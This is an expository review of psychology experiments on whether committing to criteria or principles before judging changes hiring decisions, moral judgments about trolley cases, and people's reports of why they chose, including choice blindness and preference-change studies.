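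People who thought of themselves as highly objective did shift their criteria, but in favour of women. In 2005, the people who believed most in their own objectivity were the ones who shifted their criteria to favour men. This is roughly what we would expect if people bend criteria toward the answer they prefer and the preferred answer has changed. But the pattern is from one subgroup, and a theory that can explain a shift in either direction needs an independent measure of what people wanted.

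Tierney and colleagues consider two reasons why men might now favour women. Some participants may hold feminist views, and others may have taken part in enough studies to guess the purpose and avoid looking sexist. Both explanations received some support, since people who strongly rejected sexism and people who had done similar studies tended to favour the woman. They lean toward the second explanation, because men are more likely than women to say they fear seeming sexist but less likely to support feminism. They also threatened some participants' self-image before the task and boosted that of others. Men whose self-image was threatened favoured the woman less, but did not prefer the man. This fits the original idea that motives affect hiring judgments, but it was a new test, not a replication of an earlier result.

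Tierney and colleagues did not vary whether people stated their criteria before or after reading about the applicant, so they did not test whether the commitment result in Uhlmann and Cohen's third experiment replicates. That result does look less secure, because the effect that commitment was supposed to remove did not reappear. The new data also suggest that commitment has limits. The men preferred women although criteria did not shift overall, so the preference may have affected their ratings in some other way, which fixing the criteria would not necessarily have prevented.

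### Choosing between research methods

Judgments about how far to trust research provide a better test of commitment. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper showed that people with strong opinions on the death penalty judged the quality of studies by their results rather than their methods. A reader who dislikes a result can nearly always find a fault in the method, just as the manager can find a criterion on which an applicant does badly.

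Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, asked whether people would still do this if they had to judge the method first. In Study 6, parents and people who expected to have children read about studies of how home care and day care affect children's development. The studies used either random assignment, in which chance decides which children go to day care, or statistical matching, in which researchers compare children from similar families that chose different care. Some participants said which method was more valid before they learned the results, and others only after.

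Participants who had not committed themselves rejected the method and findings of a study that contradicted their beliefs about child care. Those who had changed their beliefs more in response to the evidence, and their prior beliefs did not predict how they evaluated it. Ebersole preregistered his predictions about commitment and used a large sample, so this is firmer evidence for the effect of commitment than the police chief experiment.

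Ebersole's earlier studies found something similar with predictions instead of criteria. People took a difficult anagram test and reported how well they had expected to do, either before or after the test. Those who predicted beforehand were further from their actual scores and then revised their opinion of their own verbal ability more. Someone who sees a poor score first can report having expected about that score, which leaves no surprise to explain. Ebersole also checked whether people were misremembering their initial ratings of their verbal ability, but this did not seem to explain the effect.

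The child care study also bears on whether people bend their criteria because they want a certain answer, as suggested so far, or because they expect it. Wishes and expectations usually agree, since people who plan to use day care tend to believe it is harmless. An earlier experiment by Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross looked at people who planned to use day care but believed that home care was better. They favoured whichever method made day care look good, so their wishes seemed to influence them more than their expectations did.

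Tierney and colleagues found the reverse when they reanalysed Ebersole's larger sample. People in this position judged the methods according to their beliefs, and their wishes did not predict their evaluations. Actual parents, who had more to justify, were no more biased than people who only expected to become parents. Tierney and colleagues planned this analysis after Ebersole had collected the data, but it gives some reason to doubt that commitment works by restraining wishful thinking, since there was apparently none to restrain in this study.

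### Whether commitment improves the judgment

Bending criteria toward what one expects, rather than what one wants, is less obviously wrong, because a surprising result is some evidence of a faulty method. For example, if a bathroom scale shows that a grown man weighs 20 kilograms, he is right to blame the scale.

Suppose a mother is 80% sure that home care is better for children than day care, and thinks it equally likely that a certain research method is sound or unsound. A study with a sound method gives the right answer 90% of the time, and one with an unsound method 50% of the time. She then reads that a study using this method favours day care. A sound method would give that result with probability

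0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26,

and an unsound one with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the method is sound falls from 50% to 0.26/(0.26 + 0.5), or about 34%. If the study had favoured home care, the chance would have risen to about 60%. She ought to think better of the method when it agrees with her, which is the tilt that commitment removed in Ebersole's study.

She should also revise her view of child care. With the same numbers, her confidence that home care is better should fall from 80% to about 63%. If she dismisses the study, it stays at 80%, which is too high. If she has committed herself to treating the method as sound, it falls to 31%, which is too low given her original doubts about the method. So the larger change of belief among Ebersole's committed participants was an improvement only if the method they had endorsed deserved their trust. It probably did for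 those who chose random assignment, which is generally the stronger of the two methods. But the result can't show that people in general reason better when they commit themselves first.

The police chief experiment is a clearer case of improvement because the man and the woman had the same qualifications. The 1.53-point gap between their ratings was therefore a mistake, whatever a police chief needs, and committing to criteria beforehand removed it. We still don't know whether a rating of 6.06 or 5.07 more accurately predicts how well the man would have done the job.

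Giving two applicants with the same scores the same rating doesn't make that rating accurate. Suppose the best weight for references is actually 0.7, so that the manager should give both applicants, who have 9 for references and 3 for education, a 7.2. When she adjusted the weight to suit each applicant, she gave 7.8 and 6.0, which are wrong by 0.6 and 1.2 points. Now suppose she commits to a weight of 0.2 because she overvalues degrees. Both applicants get 4.2, which is wrong by 3 points. A language model that writes a scoring rubric before it grades also risks applying a bad rule consistently.

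A poor rule is more likely when the person knows little about the cases to come. A manager who has never hired for a job may learn what it requires partly by reading applications, and one applicant may have a relevant skill she hadn't thought of. If she has to ignore that skill because it isn't in her rule, her judgment will be worse. She could revise the rule and rate everybody again, which would let her use what she learned and still treat the applicants equally. But she could also revise it to help the applicant from her home town, and it would be hard for anyone, including her, to tell which she had done.

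Committing to a rule in advance also doesn't remove all bias. If the manager knows that people from her home town rarely have degrees but know the area well, she can write "local knowledge" into the rule before any file arrives. The rule then favors the kind of applicant she prefers, even though she couldn't fit it to a particular person. And if the rule includes a vague criterion such as leadership, she can keep its weight fixed and still read more leadership into one file than another. The raters in 2005 did not distort the applicants' traits in this way, perhaps because the descriptions were clear enough to prevent it, but real files are often less clear.

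A researcher who wants to know how men ordinarily choose a police chief needs to explain the ratings they give without stating criteria first, 6.06 and 4.53. Criteria stated beforehand would instead explain the ratings men give after stating them, 5.07 and 5.31.

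## How moral principles and particular cases change each other

Setting criteria before reading any files may change how a manager judges applicants, but people can also change a rule to fit judgments they have already made. Many moral philosophers think they should. For example, someone who believes in always saving the most lives may also believe that a surgeon must not kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five dying ones. These beliefs conflict, so to be consistent, that person must accept the killing, revise the principle or abandon it.

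Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, describe reflective equilibrium, a widely used method in which philosophers revise their principles or their judgments about cases until the two fit together. Philosophers disagree about which they should usually revise when the two conflict. Lerner (2013) distinguishes generalists, who by default keep the principle, from particularists, who by default keep the judgment about the case.

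When a principle conflicts with a judgment about a particular case, either can change. Suppose the woman is 80% sure of her principle and 95% sure that the surgeon would do wrong. The two beliefs can't both be true, so her probabilities should add up to at most 100%, but they add up to 175%. She has to give up at least 75 points. Taking all 75 from the principle would leave her 5% sure of it, while taking them all from the case would leave her 20% sure that the surgeon would do wrong. She will probably take most of them from the belief she holds less firmly. But if she has just told somebody one of the two, she may be reluctant to take it back, in which case the order of the questions would affect her answers.

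Researchers can vary the order in which people read cases to test whether they judge the cases by their principles. If people do, and their principles are stable, it should make no difference which of two cases they read first. If people instead endorse principles that fit the judgments they have just made, anything that changes those judgments may also change the principles.

### The switch and the footbridge

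Most of the experiments use two cases from philosophy. In the switch case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path. Most people accept flipping the switch but not pushing the man.

The doctrine of double effect is the standard justification for treating the cases differently. It holds that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. The man's body stops the boxcar, so the plan works only if he is hit. The rescue doesn't depend on the person on the side track, and would go better if the track were empty.

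In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) asked professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities to rate both actions, and varied which case came first. People who read the footbridge case first tended to give the two actions the same rating, but only about half of those who read the switch case first did. The order effects were about the same size in all three groups, and were no smaller among philosophers with a doctorate and expertise in ethics.

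At the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether using one person's death as a means of saving several is better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. "Worse" fits the doctrine of double effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that among philosophers who had read the switch case first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read the footbridge case first.

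The gap was larger when the experimenters also varied the order of two cases about moral luck. (A drunk driver who kills a child may seem more to blame than one who drives just as badly and hits a tree.) Among philosophers who saw both pairs in the order that favored rating the two cases differently, 70% endorsed the doctrine of double effect. Among those who saw both pairs in the order that favored equal ratings, 28% did. For philosophers with a doctorate and expertise in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. All the philosophers had read the same cases by the time they answered the question about the doctrine, and most must have known it for years.

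The order of the cases also affected philosophers' endorsement of a principle about moral luck, but not their endorsement of one that distinguishes harmful acts from harmful omissions. Non-philosophers showed the opposite pattern. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them did not connect the abstract question about double effect with stories they had read much earlier. Philosophers can presumably see at once which principle would justify their ratings. If so, their training makes their stated principles more consistent with their judgments, but no better at explaining how they reached those judgments.

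Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers' skill shows mainly in how they find principles to justify their judgments, and that the judgments depend on the same things as everyone else's. A reader of his blog objected that a particularist is supposed to fit principles to cases, so it was good method for the philosophers to do this. Schwitzgebel replied that people can reach a true principle this way, but that the judgments here depended on the order of the cases, which the philosophers wouldn't accept as a reason. This seems a fair reply, since nobody would defend the doctrine of double effect by citing which case they read first.

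### Asking philosophers to reflect

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tried to remove the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half were told to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to different versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 seconds for the other half, who received no special instructions.

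Everyone rated the switch case and one other case on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The other case was either the footbridge case or a version in which the bystander pulls a lever to drop a person through a trap door into the boxcar's path.

| Action | Average badness when read first | Average badness when read second | Size of the difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
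| Flipping the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Opening the trap door | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Pushing the man | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The share of people who rated the switch and footbridge cases the same was 24% when the switch case came first and 45% when it came second. Reflection made people more likely to rate the two actions differently in either order, but it did not detectably reduce the order effect. Philosophers who knew these cases well, who called themselves experts on them, or who said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected by order than other philosophers.

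This time, though, the order of the cases did not shift philosophers' endorsement of double effect. Of the philosophers, 59% endorsed it when the switch case came first and 62% when that case came second, a small difference in the opposite direction from the 2012 result. The confidence interval ran from 12 points in that opposite direction to 6 points in the same direction as in 2012, so it excludes the 16-point gap found then. The difference among non-philosophers, 51% and 58%, was also in the opposite direction, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman have no explanation for it.

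Some weakening of the effect on the principle is expected, because the order of the cases changed fewer philosophers' ratings. Averaged over ethics specialists and other philosophers, the share who rated the two actions the same was about 14 percentage points higher when the switch case came second. If everyone whose ratings changed in this way had also rejected double effect, endorsement of it would have fallen by the same amount, but the confidence interval suggests that fewer than half did. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the new questionnaire put other dilemmas between the boxcar cases and the question about principle, left out the moral luck cases, and asked half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few to show whether these changes explain the weaker effect.

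The trap-door case provides better evidence that people choose principles to fit their reactions. Both the man on the bridge and the person on the trap door die as a means of saving the five, so double effect treats them alike. The main difference is that the bystander pushes the man on the bridge with his own hands. People judged this worse, and non-philosophers who had read the footbridge case were more likely to endorse double effect than those who had read the trap-door case (60% compared with 50%). Among philosophers, the difference was not significant (63% compared with 57%). Some people apparently disliked the pushing, wanted a principle that would separate the two cases, and agreed to one that has nothing to do with pushing. That principle fits their ratings but does not accurately describe how they judged.

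### Why disapproval carries over more than approval

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, noticed that earlier studies hardly ever found people much more willing to push the man after they had approved of flipping the switch. We would expect that increase if people simply wanted to be consistent. In an experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, 94% of people accepted flipping the switch when they read that case first, and 78% when they had just read the footbridge case. Acceptance of pushing the man was 46% in one order and 48% in the other. Wiegmann and colleagues also reanalysed experiments by Petrinovich and O'Neill and found much the same pattern.

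They propose that a person is most likely to transfer a judgment from one case to the next when she disapproved of the action in the first, people normally approve of the action in the second, and the two cases seem similar in the ways that matter morally. The last condition implies that a series of intermediate cases between the footbridge and the switch should strengthen the effect, since each would closely resemble the one before. Their own experiment largely confirmed the one-way pattern. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger sample shows that the pattern isn't absolute, because people were slightly more lenient about pushing the man after reading the switch case.

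Wiegmann and colleagues measure transfer against how people judge a case on its own. Anyone who reads a case first is in effect in a judgment-only arm for that case, so these experiments can show which of the two judgments changed.

One possible reason for the pattern is that a prohibition covers more than a permission. Someone who rejects pushing the man may think it is wrong to kill one person to save five, which applies equally to the switch. Someone who accepts flipping the switch has agreed only that killing one to save five is sometimes acceptable, so she can still reject pushing without contradicting herself. People may also feel more strongly about pushing, in which case, by the arithmetic above, their judgment about the switch should change more.

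Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve consistency, is that the footbridge case draws attention to the person who dies, whom people might otherwise have overlooked when they thought about the switch. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) compares these explanations in five studies with 1,023 people in total, nearly all without legal training, who decided pairs of civil or criminal cases. In one pair, a patient wants to kill himself in the hospital so that his organs can save two other people, and he and the hospital ask a court whether this would be lawful. The patient has multiple sclerosis in one case and long-term depression in the other.

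Order affected these decisions too. In each pair, people judged one case much the same whether it came first or second, but their answers to the other changed. Sometimes the answers moved away from the decision in the first case, which a wish to be consistent can't explain. For example, a request that seems doubtful on its own might look better after a worse one. Another possible explanation is that the first case draws attention to certain facts. But when the researchers tried to draw attention to those facts directly, the effect did not appear, which is some evidence against that explanation too. Order effects are a practical worry in law because a court's first decision can set a precedent that binds other courts for decades, while a person's first answer mostly affects her own later ones.

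### A counterexample to a principle

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested whether one case can make people give up a principle they normally accept. The principle was that, when lives are at stake, people should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". The researchers used the organ case as the counterexample because nearly everyone rejects killing the patient.

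In the first experiment, 195 people judged six short stories online. For one group, the last story was the organ case, which the control group never saw. Everyone then moved a slider to show how far they agreed with the principle, and rated five other statements meant to hide the purpose of the study. The slider had no numbers, so that answers would be hard to remember and repeat. About six hours later, 67 people came back and rated the principle again. Among these 67, those who had read the organ case agreed with the principle less than the control group did, both immediately (d = 0.79) and six hours later (d = 0.59).

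A second experiment, in which 117 people returned, repeated this and added two groups who rated the principle only after the delay. These two groups had no earlier answer to repeat, but the one that had read the organ case still agreed with the principle less. A random person from the group that hadn't read the case would have about a 67% chance of agreeing more strongly than a random person from the group that had, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

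Horne and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate the principle before reading the case. Random assignment makes it reasonable to think the case caused the difference, but without earlier ratings we can't tell how many individuals changed their minds or by how much. Asking for those ratings, however, could have affected later answers. People who had just agreed that they should "always" save the most lives might have been more lenient toward the surgeon, or defended the principle to avoid looking foolish.

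It is also unclear whether people changed a belief. Horne and colleagues admit that some participants may not have thought of killing an innocent person when they read "whatever means necessary". Reading the organ case first may have shown them what they were being asked to agree to. Lerner notes that people often endorse false universal statements, such as "All ducks lay eggs". Someone reminded that male ducks don't lay eggs will stop agreeing, but she hasn't learned anything new about ducks. People may likewise agree with "always save the most lives" without taking "always" literally until they consider a case where it matters.

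### Principles that suit a preferred conclusion

People sometimes want a certain answer to a moral question. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) gave 88 students a version of the footbridge case in which a man throws someone in front of a trolley to save 100 musicians. The victim was either Tyrone Payton, killed to save members of the New York Philharmonic, or Chip Ellsworth III, killed to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The names were meant to suggest a black man and a white man. Politically liberal students were more willing to endorse sacrificing one person for many when the victim was Chip. More conservative students made no reliable distinction.

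In another study, about military attacks that kill civilians, conservatives were more likely to accept the deaths for the sake of a greater good when Americans killed Iraqis than when Iraqis killed Americans. Liberals showed no reliable difference.

Students could defend this if they believed that race or nationality ought to count, so Study 2 tested whether they did. Each of 38 students read both trolley stories, in one order or the other, and after each story rated the killing and their agreement with general principles. Liberals who read about Tyrone first were less willing to accept the sacrifice than liberals who read about Chip first, and this difference persisted when each group read the other story. The first and second sets of answers correlated at 0.98, and 24 students gave exactly the same scores both times. All 38 wrote that race should not affect such decisions.

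The first victim's name seems to have influenced which principle the liberals endorsed, and they then applied that principle to the second victim even though it no longer suited them. A researcher who saw only the second set of answers would find that the principle and the judgment agreed, but could not tell that the principle came from a reaction to the first victim's name.

The evidence for the first step is weaker in Study 2 than in the study of 88 students. The reported statistics imply that the analysis counted each student's two answers as separate evidence, although the second was nearly a copy of the first. Counting each student once would roughly halve the test statistic, and the influence of the first name would probably no longer be significant. The high correlation does not depend on this double counting, but it may exaggerate how far people carried over a principle, because the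 general statements were the same both times and students could repeat their earlier answers without thinking about the second story.

### How much answers move on their own

People also change their moral judgments when nobody tries to influence them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people to rate what someone should do in six dilemmas, then repeated the questions in the same order six to eight days later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66. About half of the ratings (49%) changed, typically by about two points on a seven-point scale, and 14% crossed the midpoint, meaning that the person switched between thinking the agent should act and thinking the agent should not.

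Few of these changes seem to have come from further thought. When 241 of the participants answered a third time, only 16% said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them. Those who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again. Some of the changes may just be due to careless use of the scale.

If a researcher asks for a judgment, then for a principle, and a week later for the judgment again, about one answer in seven may therefore reverse even if stating the principle had no effect. These random changes should be equally common in every randomly assigned group, so they can't explain the differences between groups in the experiments above, but they do make small effects harder to detect.

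The organ case was the steadiest of the six dilemmas, with only 8% of ratings crossing the midpoint. This may be why people in Horne and colleagues' experiments changed their view of the principle but not their judgment about the surgeon. In general, principles don't seem much steadier than judgments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two earlier studies of agreement with general moral statements, in which correlations between one occasion and the next ranged from 0.46 to 0.82.

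### Putting the principle first

Very few experiments test the other direction, from principles to cases. The closest are three studies in *Should I save or should I not kill?* (Broeders, van den Bos and colleagues, 2011), which made either "Save lives" or "Do not kill" come to mind more easily before people considered footbridge dilemmas. That rule influenced whether people were willing to intervene, even when the experimenters showed it too briefly for people to notice. This is surprising, given how little people's judgments about the footbridge change after they read the switch case.

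However, the experimenters chose the rule, and participants did not have to say they believed it. Researchers do not appear to have tested whether people who first state a principle of their own then judge moral dilemmas differently from people who state none. In a similar experiment, Ng and colleagues found that thinking about reasons made people follow norms more closely, but their participants thought about reasons for a choice in a case they had already read.

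Lombrozo (2009), in *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*, found among 336 people that those whose general commitments emphasized consequences tended to judge trolley cases differently from those whose commitments emphasized duties, though the match was far from perfect. This correlation would appear whether people judged cases by their principles or chose principles to fit their judgments, so surveys like this one can't show which influences the other.

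## What people report after they have chosen

Asking people for reasons only after they have made a judgment keeps the question from influencing the judgment, as long as they didn't expect to be asked. But they may still look for something to justify the judgment, as the manager did when she found the warm references.

### Reasons that a stranger could give

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked why they did something, people infer an answer from mostly shared theories about what makes people act. The answer can still be right. A man who says he took an umbrella because it looked like rain is probably correct, but a neighbour could have given the same reason without asking him.

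In their best-known experiment, shoppers judged which of several identical pairs of stockings was the best. Shoppers tended to favour the pairs on the right but explained their choices by quality, not position. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call the task contrived because people rarely have to choose between identical products. The shoppers' explanations may also have been partly true. A shopper who handled the pairs from left to right may have liked the last one best while she was holding it. Position would then have affected how the stockings felt to her, and she would have chosen them for how they felt.

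Nisbett and Wilson also proposed a test in which researchers give observers a general description of a situation and ask them to predict how people will react. The researchers then compare the observers' accounts with those of people who were in the situation. If the observers are just as accurate, people probably have no private information about their reasons. Researchers tried this in the 1980s but did not settle the question. One difficulty is that someone may have private information and still report no more accurately than an observer.

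### Swapped photographs

Johansson and colleagues got people to explain choices they had not made, so the explanations could not describe how they had chosen. A participant looks at photographs of two women and points to the one he finds more attractive. The experimenter then hands him a photograph and asks why he chose it. On some trials, she uses a card trick to give him the one he rejected. In the original experiments, published in 2005, people noticed at most 26% of the swaps. The researchers call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

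For the 2006 paper, 80 people chose one option from each of 15 pairs, with four seconds to look at each pair. They explained six of their choices, three of which the experimenter had swapped, and noticed 27.5% of the swaps. After removing the detected swaps and a few bad recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones.

The researchers had expected large differences, with people sounding vaguer, less warm and more hesitant about a face they had not chosen. They compared more than 30 measures, including hedges such as "I suppose", pauses, laughter, nouns and adjectives. Only two differed significantly, and only when the experimenter had encouraged people to talk for up to a minute. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words about real choices and 7.8% of the words about swapped ones, while positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. With so many comparisons, two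 such differences could easily arise by chance, and neither appeared in the recordings from 2005. The same measures showed more than twenty differences between men and women, so they were not simply too crude.

Some of the explanations were plainly false. A person who had picked a dark-haired woman might explain that he loved blondes. The experiments show that people can explain a choice they never made without noticing anything odd, but not how often people make up explanations when nobody has tricked them. Explanations of real choices sound much like the ones given in these experiments, but that doesn't mean they are also made up. Lies and true statements sound alike too, which is why most people are bad at telling them apart. The participants were also looking at the photograph when they answered, which could have prompted them to describe whatever was in it.

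### Whether choosing changes what people like

Someone may also honestly report opinions that have changed since she chose. Psychologists have tested for this since 1956 with an experiment devised by Jack Brehm. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. The spread is the resulting increase in the gap between the two ratings.

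One explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something good, which people relieve by thinking less of what they gave up. Another is self-perception, the idea that people learn what they like by seeing what they choose. Either way, a manager who has just picked one of two equally good applicants would soon think her choice had been obvious.

Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argue that people's ratings of two options can move apart after a choice even if nobody changes her mind. Suppose a large group of people each rate two posters, A and B, at 7. Ratings are imprecise, so few of them like the posters exactly equally. Say that half really like A one point more, and half B. Each person then chooses the poster she really prefers. When they all rate the posters again, their new errors cancel out on average, so the average gap between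 the chosen and rejected posters grows from 0 to 1. This could be mistaken for an effect of choosing, though each person already preferred the poster she chose.

People don't have to choose perfectly for this to happen. If they take the poster they really prefer 80% of the time, the average spread is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

A control group that rates twice without choosing doesn't solve the problem. Researchers who use one normally drop the participants, about a quarter, who chose the item they had first rated lower. They can't drop the same sort of people from the control group, because they don't know what anyone in it would have chosen.

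Chen and Risen find a similar mistake in an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom, who let four-year-olds choose between two of three stickers that they seemed to like equally. When the children then chose between the rejected sticker and the third one, they took the rejected one only 37% of the time. A child who rejects B because she prefers A must rank the three stickers ABC, ACB or CAB. C beats B in two of those orders, so she should take B only about a third of the time even if her tastes never change. The result therefore doesn't show that rejecting a sticker made the children like it less.

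To measure the effect of choosing itself, Chen and Risen had students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the ones they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half the students made this choice before the second ranking, and the other half made it afterward. In the first study, this was one of twelve choices that might determine their prize, while in the second, students knew they would receive the print they chose.

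| Average spread, in ranks | Choice between the rankings | Choice after both rankings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, 80 students | 2.20 | 1.75 | 0.45 |
| Second study, 100 students | 1.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The spread among students who had not yet chosen can't be an effect of choosing, so a large part of the usual result is spurious. Choosing could still have a real effect. The difference is not significant in either study, but it comes close in the second (p = .06), and roughly pooling the two studies gives a difference of 0.8 ranks, with a 95% interval from about zero to 1.6.

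Chen and Risen also claimed to prove that the usual experiment must produce a positive spread. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that this is false in general, though true when the two items start with equal ratings, as in the poster example. If one item starts well ahead, part of its lead is probably luck, so the lead tends to shrink at the second rating, which can make the spread negative. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the experiment is flawed, but they still think decades of positive results probably reflect something real.

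Other researchers avoided the problem by making sure that choices could not reveal preferences. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, told 21 people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash up too briefly to see, and asked them to choose one anyway. In fact, only nonsense symbols appeared. The screen then showed two destinations and marked the one the person had supposedly chosen. People rated these destinations higher afterwards, while their ratings of the rejected ones did not change. Ratings did not change in two further experiments in which a computer openly made the choice. Believing that they have chosen something therefore seems to make people rate it higher, although the effect is small and picking between two invisible options is not much like an ordinary decision.

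The card trick gives stronger evidence. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people chose between faces, explained some of their choices, and later chose from the same pairs again. They picked the same face 93.3% of the time when the experimenter had not swapped it, and 56.6% when she had. When they had not noticed the swap, they picked the same face 43.8% of the time, so they usually chose the one they had originally rejected. When they rated the faces one by one at the end, they rated their original choice an average of 1.2 points higher than the other face on a ten-point scale without a swap, and 0.2 points higher with one. The experimenters had decided at random which choices to swap, so existing preferences can't explain the difference.

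In a second experiment, people who held the rejected photograph for ten seconds, knowing that they had rejected it, made the same choice again 78.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% after a swap. Just looking at the rejected face for longer therefore does not explain the lower rate after a swap either.

These experiments lack a comparison that is important for studying rule reports, because everyone who received a swapped photograph also had to explain why they had chosen it. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of believing one chose a face from the effect of explaining the choice. Someone who has just praised a woman's eyes may choose her again partly because of what he said.

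### Opinions that shift before the decision

People's opinions can also move toward a decision before they announce it. In *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) gave students a legal case in which a software company, Quest, blames its collapse on a message that an investor named Smith posted online. The two sides disagree on six points, such as whether Smith acted out of spite and whether the internet is more like a newspaper or a telephone system.

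Students first answered similar questions about unrelated people and companies. They rated the arguments after reading the case, and again after giving a verdict. Their support for Quest's position was scored from −5 to 5. The table shows how much higher that score was among students who eventually ruled for Quest than among those who ruled for Smith.

| Instructions when reading the case | Before the case | After reading it | After the verdict |
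|---|---|---|---|
| Put off deciding | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Memorize the arguments | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Decide later, wait for more information, or prepare to explain the arguments to someone | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

In every experiment, about three-quarters or more of the movement came before the verdict, even when students did not know they would have to give one. In the first experiment, saying which way they were leaning before rather than after rating the arguments made no detectable difference, though each group had only about 25 students.

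Chen and Risen's objection applies here too, because grouping students by verdict reveals opinions that the first ratings may have measured badly. But each student's opinions also became more consistent with one another, and that result doesn't depend on the grouping. At first, a student's opinion about newspapers and the internet hardly predicted her opinion about an investor's motives. After she had read the case, her answers on most points tended to favour the same side, although the points had little logical connection.

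Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, looked for the same shift in choices between snacks. Some of their 178 participants rated both snacks while choosing, before they reported a choice. These ratings were further apart than earlier ones, and they partly moved back afterwards. People whose ratings moved further apart also chose faster and with more confidence. However, participants may have decided before they gave these ratings, even though they had not yet reported a choice.

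This makes it harder to say what counts as an accurate report. Suppose a student rules for Smith and says that free speech on the internet mattered most to her. That may be how she saw the case when she reached her verdict, but she may have come to value free speech so highly only because she was already leaning toward Smith. Her report would then describe how she weighed the considerations by the end, rather than the weights that first made her lean toward Smith.

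### How well people know their own weights

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, provide the strongest evidence against the view that people merely guess at their reasons. Their five studies included 1,144 people. In three, each participant made 100 choices between two options described by nine attributes. Two of these three used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. One gave everybody the same set of choices, and the other gave each person a new set. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Participants learned that they would have to report how they had chosen only after they had made their last choice.

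The researchers estimated each person's attribute weights from her choices. In their basic model, the value of a home is a weighted sum of its scores, as in the poster example, and

log-odds of choosing A = b × (value of A − value of B),

where b measures how consistently she picks the home she values more. Suppose she gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores the rest. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.4 and 0.9. Then A is worth 0.715 and B 0.48. If b is 5, the log-odds is 1.175, so she should choose A about 76% of the time. The researchers worked backwards from the 100 choices to the weights that best explained them.

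People often simplify such choices, so the researchers also fitted models with three shortcuts. A person might use only one attribute, give equal weight to every attribute she cares about, or consider which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. Combining these shortcuts with full weighing gives six possible methods. Only 40% of people seemed to weigh everything fully. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, which probably made people's reports look worse than they were. When the researchers tested the procedure on simulated choosers, it recovered their weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them.

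After their choices, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones they had cared about at all, and named the most important one. They also said whether each shortcut described how they had chosen. For each person, the main score was the correlation between the nine weights she reported and the nine estimated from her choices. A score of 1 would mean she got the relative sizes of the weights exactly right.

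| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average correlation, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Share who reported the right method (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people in the home studies used only one attribute, so they could score 1 just by naming it. But as the table shows, the others did nearly as well. Individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. People who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate.

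The scoring may have made people's reports look more accurate than they were. The researchers combined each person's three kinds of answer according to the method her choices suggested. If she seemed to have used only one attribute, her answer about the most important attribute counted most, even if she had also claimed to care about several others. However, the researchers report similar results with other ways of scoring.

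The last two of the five studies used Nisbett and Wilson's test again, with much better-informed observers. Each of 421 observers watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant and then reported that person's weights and method. Only the observers earned more money for accurate answers, but the original participants still did better. Their average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. The original participants were also more likely to report the right method.

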